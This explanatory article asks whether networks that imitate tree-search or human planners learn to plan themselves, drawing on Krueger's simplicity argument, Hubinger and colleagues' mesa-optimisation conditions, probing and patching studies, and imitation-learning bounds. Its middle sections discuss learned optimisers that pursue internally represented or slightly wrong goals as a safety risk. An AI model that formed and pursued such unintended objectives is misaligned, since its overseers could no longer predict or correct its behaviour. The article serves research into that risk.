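# Do neural networks that copy long-horizon planners learn to plan?

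## What it would mean for a network to plan

Imitation learning trains a neural network (the student) to reproduce the choices of another decision-maker (the teacher). The student receives many examples of situations paired with the teacher's choices, and training adjusts its weights until its outputs match those choices. In the simplest version, often called behavioural cloning, the student predicts the teacher's action in each situation. Teachers may be people, programs or other networks, and many of them plan. For example, a chess player considers some of the possible replies before moving, and a route-finder compares roads before recommending one. A student that copies such a teacher may not learn to plan itself. It may instead learn shortcuts that give the same answers as the teacher on familiar cases and wrong answers elsewhere. The difference affects what the student will do in new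 situations. It also matters for safety, because a system that plans can reach a goal in ways that nobody showed it.

A planner is a process that chooses actions by predicting where they lead and comparing the outcomes against a goal. Its horizon is how far ahead, in steps or time, it considers consequences. To predict, it needs a world model, a representation from which it can work out the result of an action. A world model can be as simple as a ten-by-ten grid of ones and zeros that records which pieces of a maze are present. The maze-solving agent in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* searches such a grid for the shortest route to the goal.

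### From a search to a training target

Tree search explores a branching set of possible futures and picks the first move that leads to the best of them. In most board games the full tree is far too big, so programs sample it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the standard sampling method, Monte Carlo tree search, for the board game Hex. Each simulation starts at the present position and walks down the part of the tree built so far. At every position it takes the move with the highest score

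r/n + c·√(ln N / n),

where r is the total reward from earlier simulations through that move, n the number of those simulations, N the number of visits to the position and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried. When the walk leaves the known tree, the program adds the new position, plays random moves to the end of the game, and credits the result to every move along the path. After 10,000 such simulations it plays the move it has visited most.

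The visit counts are what a student can learn from. Suppose a program runs 100 simulations, of which 70 begin with move A, 25 with B and 5 with C. Dividing by 100 gives the student's target, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The student here is a policy network, one that maps a situation directly to probabilities over actions, and its loss is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the target:

loss = −[0.70 ln p(A) + 0.25 ln p(B) + 0.05 ln p(C)].

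The loss is lowest, at about 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the target. A student that outputs (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), wrongly preferring B, has a loss of 1.33. One that outputs (0.20, 0.10, 0.70), wrongly preferring C, has a loss of 1.72, because the search rarely explored C. If the student learned only from the move the search finally chose, its loss would be −ln p(A), which is 1.61 in both cases. Anthony and colleagues trained Hex networks both ways. The two predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on visit counts played about 50 Elo points stronger.

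Distillation means training a student on the outputs of another computation, usually a search or a larger network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a variant that raises each visit count to the power 1/τ before dividing, so τ = 1 leaves the example unchanged and τ = 0.5 raises A's share to 0.88. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat leading engines at chess and shogi, the network also learns to predict the final result of the game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

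The student receives only three numbers from the search. It does not receive the tree, the lines the program examined, or the reason B came out worse than A.

### What the student might learn

Many mechanisms could produce the right three numbers. The crudest is a memorised table, which pairs each training position with its answer and doesn't help with any other position. Another is a set of heuristics, rules that pick an action from features of the current situation without working out its consequences. For example, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could learn to play knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, purely from what they look like on the board.

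A student might also store an estimate of long-run value, a number for each situation that sums up how well things tend to go from there. The computation behind this number happened during training, so the student doesn't compute future events when it acts.

A network looks ahead if it uses information about specific future states or actions to choose its present action. It might consider only one line, such as a knight move, a pawn capture in reply, and then mate by the rook. Or it might consider several lines, compare them against a goal and discard the worse ones. Learned planning is look-ahead in which the network also evaluates and revises alternatives, and which it acquired in training rather than from a programmer. Following a single line is therefore look-ahead but not planning, and using tables, heuristics or stored values is neither.

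Not everyone defines planning this way. Sutton and Barto's textbook definition, which *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) repeats, counts any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. By that definition, distilling a search into a student network is planning, regardless of what the trained student does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues set aside such "background planning" and consider only planning at decision time. For them, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The agent must predict consequences somehow, but it doesn't need a separate, explicit world model. This is close to the definition of learned planning above.

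There is also a case for ignoring the mechanism. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) consider a deep network trained to emulate a planner with near-perfect fidelity. They think a definition of planning should not exclude such a network because of its internal workings, and they measure planning by its effects on behaviour. If the network matched the planner in every situation, it would be hard to say what it lacked. But training secures that match only on cases like the training cases, and a large enough lookup table could match the planner on those cases too.

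*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses another standard for planning in language models. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the model to produce the word and shape the words leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans in this sense represents *accountant* and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". The standard sets strict causal requirements but does not require the model to compare alternatives, so a model could meet it by representing a single goal, which would be look-ahead.

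### A maze with one wall added

A small example shows how these mechanisms can be indistinguishable in training. Take eight squares joined in a ring, with the goal at G:

```
U1 — U2 — U3 — U4
|               |
L1 — L2 — L3 —  G
```

The upper and lower corridors meet only at the ends. The teacher is a planner that takes the shortest route to G and goes right when two routes tie. Training covers every starting square. The teacher goes right from L1, L2, L3, U1, U2 and U3, and down from U4. The routes tie at U1, where both take four moves.

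A student could learn this perfectly by storing seven moves in a table. It could also learn the rule "step to the open neighbouring square closest to the goal in a straight line", which gives the same seven moves, or it could learn to plan. Testing the student in this maze cannot show which of the three it learned.

Now a wall separates L3 from G, and the student starts at L1. The table has no entry for the new maze, and if the student falls back on the closest entry, it moves right until it is pushing against the wall. The rule also takes the student right to L3, where the only open neighbour is L2. The student steps back to L2, but the neighbour nearest the goal is then L3, so it moves back and forth between the two forever. The planner moves up from L1, which increases its straight-line distance from the goal, and reaches the goal on its fifth move.

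Stored values fail as well. Before the wall goes up, L3 is one move from the goal, L2 two, L1 three and U1 four. A student that has memorised these distances and always steps to the lowest available number will walk into the dead end, because the numbers do not change when the maze does. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, analyse barrier tasks like this one, which go back to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. A system that computes values from a one-step model can choose correctly as soon as it learns about the barrier, while a system with stored values must first travel the new dead end. They stress that this is a difference in kind, not in learning speed.

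The successor representation is a hybrid that makes planning harder to distinguish from other ways of choosing actions. For each starting square, it stores how often the student is likely to visit every square: M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T holds the one-step transition probabilities and γ, a number below one, gives later visits less weight. Multiplying M by the rewards gives the value of every square. The student can adjust at once if the goal moves, because only the rewards change, but it fails if a wall goes up, because M is then out of date. It therefore has some of a planner's flexibility without searching when it chooses a move, and whether it passes a test for planning depends on which of these changes the test makes.

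Even with the wall in place, four of the seven starting squares do not distinguish the table, the rule and the planner, because all three take the shortest route to the goal from anywhere in the upper corridor. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with mice in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. In a fully connected maze, heading straight for the goal and following the shortest path always agreed. In a complex maze that they designed by hand, the two strategies still led to the same move from most positions. They eventually generated about 170,000 layouts by computer to find some where the strategies differed, and on those the mice mostly followed the shortest path. A collection of test problems that nobody has selected in this way may contain very few that distinguish planning from simpler strategies.

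### Where the planning could happen

A network could plan within one forward pass, a single run from input to output, using a fixed number of sequential steps. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues examined processes every position through the same 15 layers, however hard the position is.

A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so each step builds on the earlier ones. The puzzle-solving agents that Guez and colleagues introduced run the same layers several times between moves and carry the result forward. Such an agent can begin a plan on one move and finish it several moves later.

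Language models can also write their reasoning down. Each word becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text works as a scratchpad of almost any length, and people can read it. The model may also do some planning silently, inside the passes that produce each word. Ma and Rui (2026) call this latent planning in *Where's the Plan?* and note that tests of behaviour alone may underestimate it. Evidence about planning in one of these places does not carry over to another. A model that reliably works out a ten-step plan in writing may be unable to work out three steps in a single pass.

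### What would count as evidence

The obvious test is to set out-of-distribution problems, which differ from the training cases, such as larger boards or different arrangements of walls. Success is evidence against a memorised table, but weaker evidence against heuristics, since a good heuristic may also work on larger problems. Failure is ambiguous too. In the walled maze, a planner that looks only four moves ahead would find no route from L1 to the goal and would have to guess, as a network that doesn't plan would.

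Another test is to give the network extra computing time. Like the test on harder problems, it comes from the study by Guez and colleagues. If a recurrent network solves more problems when it must stand still for a few steps first, it may be using those steps to improve a plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, found such gains up to about six extra steps, after which the success rate levelled off or dipped slightly. But extra steps could also help a network that is merely settling on a heuristic answer. The test also cannot be run on a network with a single forward pass, because such a network cannot use the extra time.

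For these reasons researchers also look inside the network, using probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's internal activations. In the maze, one might record the activations while the student stands at L1 and train a probe to predict whether it will later pass through U3. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Because a probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Bush and colleagues compare theirs with probes that receive only the raw picture of the puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues use a copy of the network with random weights.

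A probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though the task doesn't require planning. Probes can also miss a plan if researchers look for it in the wrong format. Bush and colleagues found that their agent did not linearly encode which action it would take a given number of steps later, but did encode, for each square, which way it would push the boxes.

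Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its internal state, then runs it on a second input and, partway through, overwrites one piece of the state with the saved piece. If the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced, the output depends on something in that piece. The choice of inputs matters a good deal. Jenner and colleagues made small changes to chess positions and kept those that changed their network's preferred move a lot but hardly affected a weaker network. They did this to target what the stronger network had learned beyond shallow pattern-matching.

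Ma and Rui applied both methods to rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes at the end of the first line could predict the last word of the second. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models almost none did, even though probes could read the information from that state. Those models instead used the rhyming word itself when producing the rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for Gemma varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, but the gap between Gemma and the other two models is too large for that to explain.

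Patching can also miss a mechanism if the experimenter replaces too few components. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma's attention heads (the components that move information between positions), replacing up to three of the most likely heads did almost nothing, while replacing five switched 46 per cent of completions. A positive result can hold for only some inputs. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma-2-2B planned its answers to some programming tasks and improvised others word by word, with no clear rule for which.

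A successful patch may show only that a network depends on one future move. Jenner and colleagues say they tested for look-ahead along a single line of moves, not whether their network compares lines. To establish learned planning, an experiment has to show the network forming a line, evaluating it and replacing it with a better one.

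## The argument that copying a planner yields a planner

Success on familiar cases does not show that a student plans. But in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave another reason to expect planning, based on simplicity.

Krueger supposes that a learner can represent many different programs and favours simple ones among those that fit its training data. He expects such a learner, if trained to imitate a person's decisions, to closely approximate the process that produced them. In people that process involves planning, so the learner would plan too. He doesn't expect it to recover the process exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the learner might plan without that limit. Krueger worries that such a learner could be dangerous, although Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning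 is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning.

Krueger notes that the argument depends on whether long-horizon planning describes the teacher's decisions well, so the teacher need not be human. A tree-search program fits that description at least as well as a person does, because it runs the same procedure on every move, while a person may think hard about one decision and make the next out of habit.

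Krueger's claim is about the process that produces the decisions, but training only compares the network's decisions with the planner's. The claim therefore also depends on training having a bias toward simple programs.

### Counting bits

In the comments under his post, Krueger said the core of the argument is an intuition that a preference for simplicity favours something like planning over something like a lookup table. A small calculation shows where the intuition comes from.

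Suppose the teacher chooses among four actions in each case. Recording one choice takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a table covering n distinct cases takes 2n bits. Repeated cases add nothing, because the table stores each case only once. Suppose also that a planner that always agrees with the teacher takes 10,000 bits to write down, including its search procedure, world model and goal. The planner is then the shorter description once there are more than 5,000 distinct cases. At 20,000 cases, the table takes 40,000 bits, four times as many as the planner. In the ring-shaped maze described earlier, a table of the seven moves takes only 14 bits, so a preference for the shortest description would not favor planning there.

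This calculation assumes that the teacher is perfectly consistent. If the planner predicts the wrong action in 10 per cent of cases, its description must also include which cases are exceptions and what the teacher did in each. That adds about 0.63 bits per case, so the full description becomes shorter than the table only after about 7,300 cases. At an error rate of 50 per cent, this takes about 48,000 cases. At 75 per cent, the planner does no better than guessing, so the table is always shorter.

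The table is also a weak alternative to compare with the planner. Suppose a set of heuristics takes 3,000 bits to write down and agrees with the teacher in 90 per cent of cases. Even with its exceptions listed, it is shorter than the perfect planner until there are about 11,200 cases. If the heuristics agree in 99 per cent of cases, they stay shorter until there are about 72,000. With enough distinct data, a planner that is exactly right will eventually give the shorter description, but Krueger expects the student's planner to be inexact. If that planner makes as many mistakes as the heuristics and takes longer to write down, its total description will always be longer.

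One reader of the post also pointed out that the shortest program that outputs a terabyte of human decisions might be a simulation of the whole universe plus a pointer to the hard drive that holds the data. Such a program would contain the person's planning, but a learner that found the program would not have isolated that planning from everything else.

### When training might favour a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask more generally when training would produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that learned to plan in this way would be one example. They define a mesa-optimiser by its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger explained in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast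 about AI safety research, that a behavioural definition would make it hard to say how likely training is to produce an optimiser, because training selects among internal mechanisms.

Their main argument concerns variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let P be the total that training can spend and N the number of different problems, each of which needs its own policy. Training can tune the network's responses to each problem directly, or it can spend f(x) bits building a search that contributes x bits on every problem the network meets. The best choice of x maximises

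(P − f(x))/N + x.

Building the search is better than direct tuning when N is greater than f(x)/x. Suppose P is 2,000 bits, and building a search that contributes 10 bits per problem uses 1,000 of them. With 50 problems, direct tuning gives each one 40 bits, while the search and the remaining tuning together give 30. With 200 problems, direct tuning gives 10 bits and the search option gives 15. As in the comparison with the table, the planner uses a fixed amount of resources regardless of the number of cases, so it becomes the better option when there are enough of them.

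Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that it makes questionable assumptions. They posted this part of the paper on a forum, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and readers questioned two of those assumptions. One noted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, does well on many tasks with the same prediction policy, so different problems need not require different policies. Another doubted that building a search takes roughly the same amount of work however many problems there are. An efficient search has to include knowledge of its domain, and some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure.

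The paper gives several other conditions:

- Training that prefers short descriptions favours search. The authors give the example of a single long maze, where listing every turn could take more space than a general method for solving mazes.
- A larger model, or one that can store intermediate results between steps, has more room to carry out a search.
- A penalty on computing time works the other way, because it rewards heuristics worked out during training. So does a search procedure that programmers have already built into the system, since the network then has less need of its own.
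- Training must be able to reach the search by small improvements. The authors warn that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, in which case training might never find it.

They also think that training will usually produce heuristics rather than a planner when it uses far more computation than running the finished network, which they say is true of many current models.

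Most of this discussion is about reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards without being shown the right action, so planning develops only if it earns more reward. A student that copies a planner is given an answer for every training case and doesn't have to discover good actions by trial and error, which may make the intermediate steps towards a planner easier to reach. But its loss measures only how well it agrees with the teacher. If the teacher looks five moves ahead, a student that looks ten moves ahead will sometimes choose a better move and its loss will go up, whereas reinforcement learning would favour the stronger planner.

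Hubinger and colleagues come closest to Krueger's argument when they discuss modelling people. They suggest that predicting human behaviour might require something similar to human judgement, and that a system able to reason about optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to optimise. A reader objected that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesise. The objection works against the general principle that a system can do whatever it can reason about, but planning is a computation, and a student could predict a planner's choices by carrying out the same computation. There may be easier ways to predict them.

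### Objections to the argument

Krueger listed three counter-arguments himself. The teacher may have information that the student lacks. Mistakes in the copy may be harmless. And designers could choose a family of models that cannot represent planning.

The ring maze shows how hidden information could prevent a student from learning to plan. Suppose that half the time there is a wall between L3 and the goal, and that the teacher can see it but the student can't. Starting from L1, the teacher goes right when the way is clear and up when it is blocked. The two situations look identical to the student, so the best it can do is give each move a probability of one half. It can't plan around the wall unless the teacher's earlier moves reveal it. This objection is strongest for human teachers, who base their decisions on a lifetime of experience that the student can't see. It matters much less when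 the teacher is a game program, because the student usually sees the same board.

Restricting the model family would prevent planning in extreme cases. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which learns a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem cannot be one. But a student that cannot plan may fail as soon as the problem changes, as the table did in the walled maze. Anyone who raises this objection also accepts Krueger's point that flexible models have some tendency to plan, since otherwise there would be no need to restrict them.

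In a longer exchange about whether mistakes are harmless, a critic asked Krueger to imagine a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many hypotheses and drops those that the evidence rules out. It would soon reject the hypothesis that a person is an extremely powerful planner, because the person never does the dramatic things such a planner would. The remaining hypotheses would describe human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal. Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but he had in mind a neural network that learns through a series of sudden insights. It might learn to plan first and only later add the person's limits and habits, so for part of its training it would plan without them. The critic agreed that a good imitator of people would plan, and thought something would have gone badly wrong if it didn't.

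Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, does dispute it. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Vendrov argues that people associate simplicity with short programs because programmers value their own time more than the computer's. His example is bogosort, which keeps shuffling a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is useless for all but the shortest lists. When training a network, by contrast, the designer fixes the amount of computation in advance, say 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within that limit. A search would use up steps and memory that could have gone to better heuristics. A short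 program wouldn't obviously save anything either, since the network has the same number of weights either way.

This objection challenges the main assumption behind the comparison in bits. Networks do tend to learn simple functions, but Vendrov thinks the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to having small weights than to having a short description. His readers disagreed about how much the two coincide. If the two mostly coincide, the comparison carries over to neural networks. Otherwise, a network could naturally learn a large collection of heuristics even when a planner would have a much shorter description.

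Vendrov expects networks to learn to search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* invented a more extreme case. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a function called SHA-256 scrambles the string. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. No heuristic seems able to tell a good letter from a bad one, so a player apparently has to work through the possible continuations, of which there are 1,024 at the start. The reader was replying to someone who had claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, and who then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, which they admitted they could not define.

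Vendrov also added two arguments by John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, to his list of caveats. Wentworth argues first that a search can generate its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. For instance, straight-line distance in a maze is the length of the shortest route if you ignore the walls. He also argues that a search can call itself to solve parts of a problem, so it can use the same procedure for several tasks. A network benefits from this reuse only if it can run the same weights repeatedly, as recurrent networks do.

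Vendrov and Wentworth were partly using the word "search" differently. Vendrov means evaluating candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth means any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. A student could meet Wentworth's definition without comparing alternatives, so a student that meets it has not necessarily learned to plan in the sense used here.

### What each view predicts

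The two views make the same prediction about a student's answers in training, but they differ on other things that researchers can measure.

| What researchers vary or measure | If the student recovers a planner | If the student collects heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems unlike the training cases | It still chooses well, if its world model remains accurate | It fails where its heuristics and the teacher disagree |
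| Number of distinct training cases | Performance on new cases may jump once planning becomes the simpler explanation | Performance improves gradually as the heuristics cover more cases |
| More computing steps per decision | Choices improve, up to a limit | Choices improve little once the heuristics have run |
| Pattern of errors | Errors resemble those of a planner with a different horizon or goal | Errors follow surface features, such as straight-line distance |
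| Internal activity | The network forms alternatives, compares them and discards some | Features of the present situation lead directly to a move |

The condition about the world model matters because, as another reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out, search generalises well only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A student that has learned to plan but is wrong about the rules of a new environment could do worse there than one with robust heuristics.

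The views also differ on the effect of making the network larger. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors guessed that AlphaZero's network already does some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. His critic expected a larger network with the same training to stop doing anything like a tree search, because it would have room for enough heuristics.

Vendrov already expected search in random mazes, so finding a planner there would be little evidence against him. Finding one in a network trained to copy a chess program would be much stronger evidence, because chess positions contain many patterns that heuristics can exploit. He was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network than about other game-playing systems. He expected it not to search, but thought it might still generalise wrongly in the same ways as a search, because it is trained to match the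 outcome of one.

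## What theory says a copying network can and cannot acquire

Krueger and Vendrov disagree about which mechanism training favours, and no theorem shows which of them is right. Theorists have proved results about three narrower questions: how much reward a student can lose by copying imperfectly, how much computation fits into one forward pass, and what an agent must know about its environment if it can reach many goals.

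### The cost of small mistakes

A network can agree with its teacher almost all the time and still do much worse, because its mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying a teacher who never leaves the lane. One steering mistake puts the car on the edge of the road, where the network has no examples to follow, so it is likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible extra loss from compounding errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step adds a loss between 0 and 1, and the student chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the teacher encounters. The student's total loss then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. For an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, this bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a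 maximum loss of 100. Over 200 steps, it is 40 out of 200.

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that each grow with T. The student leaves the teacher's path in at most a fraction Tε of its runs, here 10 per cent, and after that it may incur the full loss on every remaining step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss does grow this fast on some tasks. In the worst case, the student makes all its mistakes on the first move. It gets that move wrong in one run out of ten, which still averages 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, and each bad run has a loss of 100. If the mistakes fall evenly over the run and the student can never recover, the expected loss is about 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the length still nearly quadruples it.

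As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose collecting the teacher's advice in the situations the student gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a student on the teacher's runs. The student then acts, and the teacher records what it would have done in each situation. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new student on everything, and repeats. A student with error rate ε in its own situations does worse than the teacher by at most uTε over T steps, where u is the most that a single wrong move can worsen the result if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

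In the example, if the teacher can always recover from a wrong move with u = 1, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1. With u = 5, it is 0.5. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. Losing the queen on move ten of a chess game may be such a case, since even a perfect teacher might not save the game.

Planning programs are convenient teachers for DAgger because they can compute an action for any situation, including ones they would never have reached themselves. In one experiment by Ross and colleagues, the teacher was a near-optimal planner for the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, and the student received only features of the screen image. DAgger performed better than earlier methods in this experiment.

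Under some conditions, plain copying from recorded demonstrations avoids the dependence on length. Suppose the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the student has a fixed list of N policies that includes the teacher's, from which it picks one that matches every move in n complete demonstrations. A policy that departs from the teacher somewhere in a fraction q of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities over the list shows that, with 99 per cent confidence, the chosen policy departs from the teacher in at most a fraction ln(100N)/n of runs. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the student loses at most R times that fraction on average.

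For instance, suppose the list contains N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, so that singling one out takes 1,000 bits, and the student trains on 70,000 games worth one point each. The student then loses at most about 0.01 points per game. This bound is the same for games of 50 moves and 500 moves, because the calculation does not involve the number of moves.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which assumes an error rate per move, so the loss can grow with every step. Here the value of a run is fixed, and a longer demonstration gives the student more moves to check against. The result also requires that the list of policies not grow with the length of the task, which holds when the same network chooses every move. If each step needed a separate policy, the number of bits would grow with T, and so would the loss.

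These bounds all concern reward on the teacher's task, and none depends on how the student chooses its moves. In the ring-shaped maze, the table, the straight-line rule and the planner all have an error rate of zero, so the bounds can't show which of the three will still work when a wall is added.

### What fits into one forward pass

The Hex program described earlier runs 10,000 simulations before each move, using the results of earlier simulations to choose which moves to explore in later ones. A student network with 15 layers computes its answer in roughly 15 sequential steps, so it cannot repeat the search, though it may reach the same answer another way.

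How much this limits planning depends on the problem. In a maze of ten squares by ten, the simplest way to find the shortest route is to spread outwards from the goal one square at a time, so a route of 90 moves takes 90 stages. A faster method works on every pair of squares at once. It finds all routes of up to two moves in one stage, up to four moves in two stages, and up to 128 moves in seven, which is enough for any route in the maze. But it has to keep track of 10,000 pairs of squares instead of 100 squares. A shallow network could therefore plan a long route if it were wide enough.

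Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. In the string game described earlier, SHA-256 runs 64 sequential rounds every turn, so following one ten-turn line takes at least 640 rounds, and nobody knows how to skip them. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also have a more general limit. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that certain constant-depth circuits can solve. Most theorists believe that many problems ordinary programs solve quickly lie outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

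A student can get round the limit by storing results. If the string game always started from the same string, the student could memorise the best letter for each position and never compute SHA-256. With many possible starting strings, it would run out of memory. The student can also approximate. This may be good enough in chess, where a rough judgement of a position is often right, but not in the string game, where changing one letter produces an unrelated hash.

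The remaining option is to write the steps out. If a language model with 15 layers writes 200 words before answering, and each word takes one forward pass, it goes through 3,000 stages. However, the later layers of one pass can affect the early layers of the next only through the word they produce. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information, far less than the internal state that produced it.

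The limit on depth therefore prevents a student network from reproducing a long sequential search in a single pass. The student could still look several moves ahead, and plan further in problems that it can work on in parallel. The limit does not determine whether training would produce such a computation.

### Copying a planner and copying a learner

In 2026, some AI safety researchers made a stronger claim, that a network can copy what a learner does at a given moment but not the process by which the learner improves. In one of their examples, a program learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million steps. Suppose designers train a transformer to predict each action in the program's whole history, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the program would have, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary activations,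 the effect of millions of further changes to the program's weights.

An ideal learner that considered every possible program would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. But a transformer can choose only among the computations that its forward pass can perform, and these sceptics doubt that any of them closely approximates that algorithm. They think the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, including its weight updates.

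The sceptics make the same point with AlphaZero. Training a network to play like one fixed version of AlphaZero is easy. But suppose a student network trains on the play of every version of AlphaZero up to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. The sceptics are confident that the student could not then improve to 3500 with no changes to its weights. AlphaZero itself would get there by playing millions more games, searching before each move and updating a network with tens of millions of weights.

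Even if this argument is right, a student may still be able to copy a planner. A tree search's world model stays the same while the search runs, so a student copying one fixed version of AlphaZero only has to find good moves using knowledge that it can store in its weights. The argument matters more for human teachers on long projects. A person who spends a year on a problem understands it differently by the end. A student might copy the person's plans from the first week and the last week without being able to get from one to the other.

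Critics reply that written reasoning supplies the missing serial steps. A model can write itself notes about what worked, and training could teach it to write notes that its early layers can interpret quickly. The sceptics answer with another thought experiment, in which developers train a language model on text without any linear algebra, then give it several textbooks on the subject to read. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and because its weights stay fixed, it has to rebuild these concepts in every forward pass. Its own notes are more text that it must interpret the same way. Nobody has run this experiment. The outcome would depend on how many layers each new concept takes and how much good notes could reduce that number, and neither side has estimated either.

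One critic described how a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in text. The model would write down a Go position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, imagine the positions that follow from the most promising moves, use them to correct its estimates, and then update its weights on the corrected estimates. Because the weights change, this example doesn't show that a copying network can keep learning after its weights are frozen.

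The experiments so far don't settle the question. Researchers have trained transformers on the recorded learning histories of other agents, and some of these students improve faster than their teachers did. Sceptics object that the students may have only learned the good strategies that appear late in the recordings. They suggest ending the recordings while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student performs better than anything in them.

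Another participant in the debate reported a small success for imitation, in which a recurrent network learned to copy a strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 plays and kept learning until the hundredth. The strategy requires only a record of how often each machine has been played and how much it has paid out, which fits easily into the network's temporary state. It is much harder to see how the changing weights of a game-playing program would fit.

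### Why reaching many goals requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, including a student trained by copying, must have learned how its environment works if it can reach a wide enough range of goals.

The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in, and that the effects of its actions follow fixed probabilities. The agent has at least two actions, takes a goal as part of its input, and does not choose at random. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

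Anyone who knows the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an action that works half the time and an agent that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals. This limit falls to 0.07 with 101 subgoals and 0.02 with 1,001.

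The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent can aim for either more than 60 openings in 100 pushes or at most 60. A competent agent aims for more than 60. With a threshold of 80, it aims for at most 80. The threshold at which the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" is roughly the percentage of pushes that open the door.

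The theorem applies only when n is greater than one. Richens and colleagues prove separately that it fails for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. An agent's success therefore implies that it has a world model only if it pursues goals over several steps.

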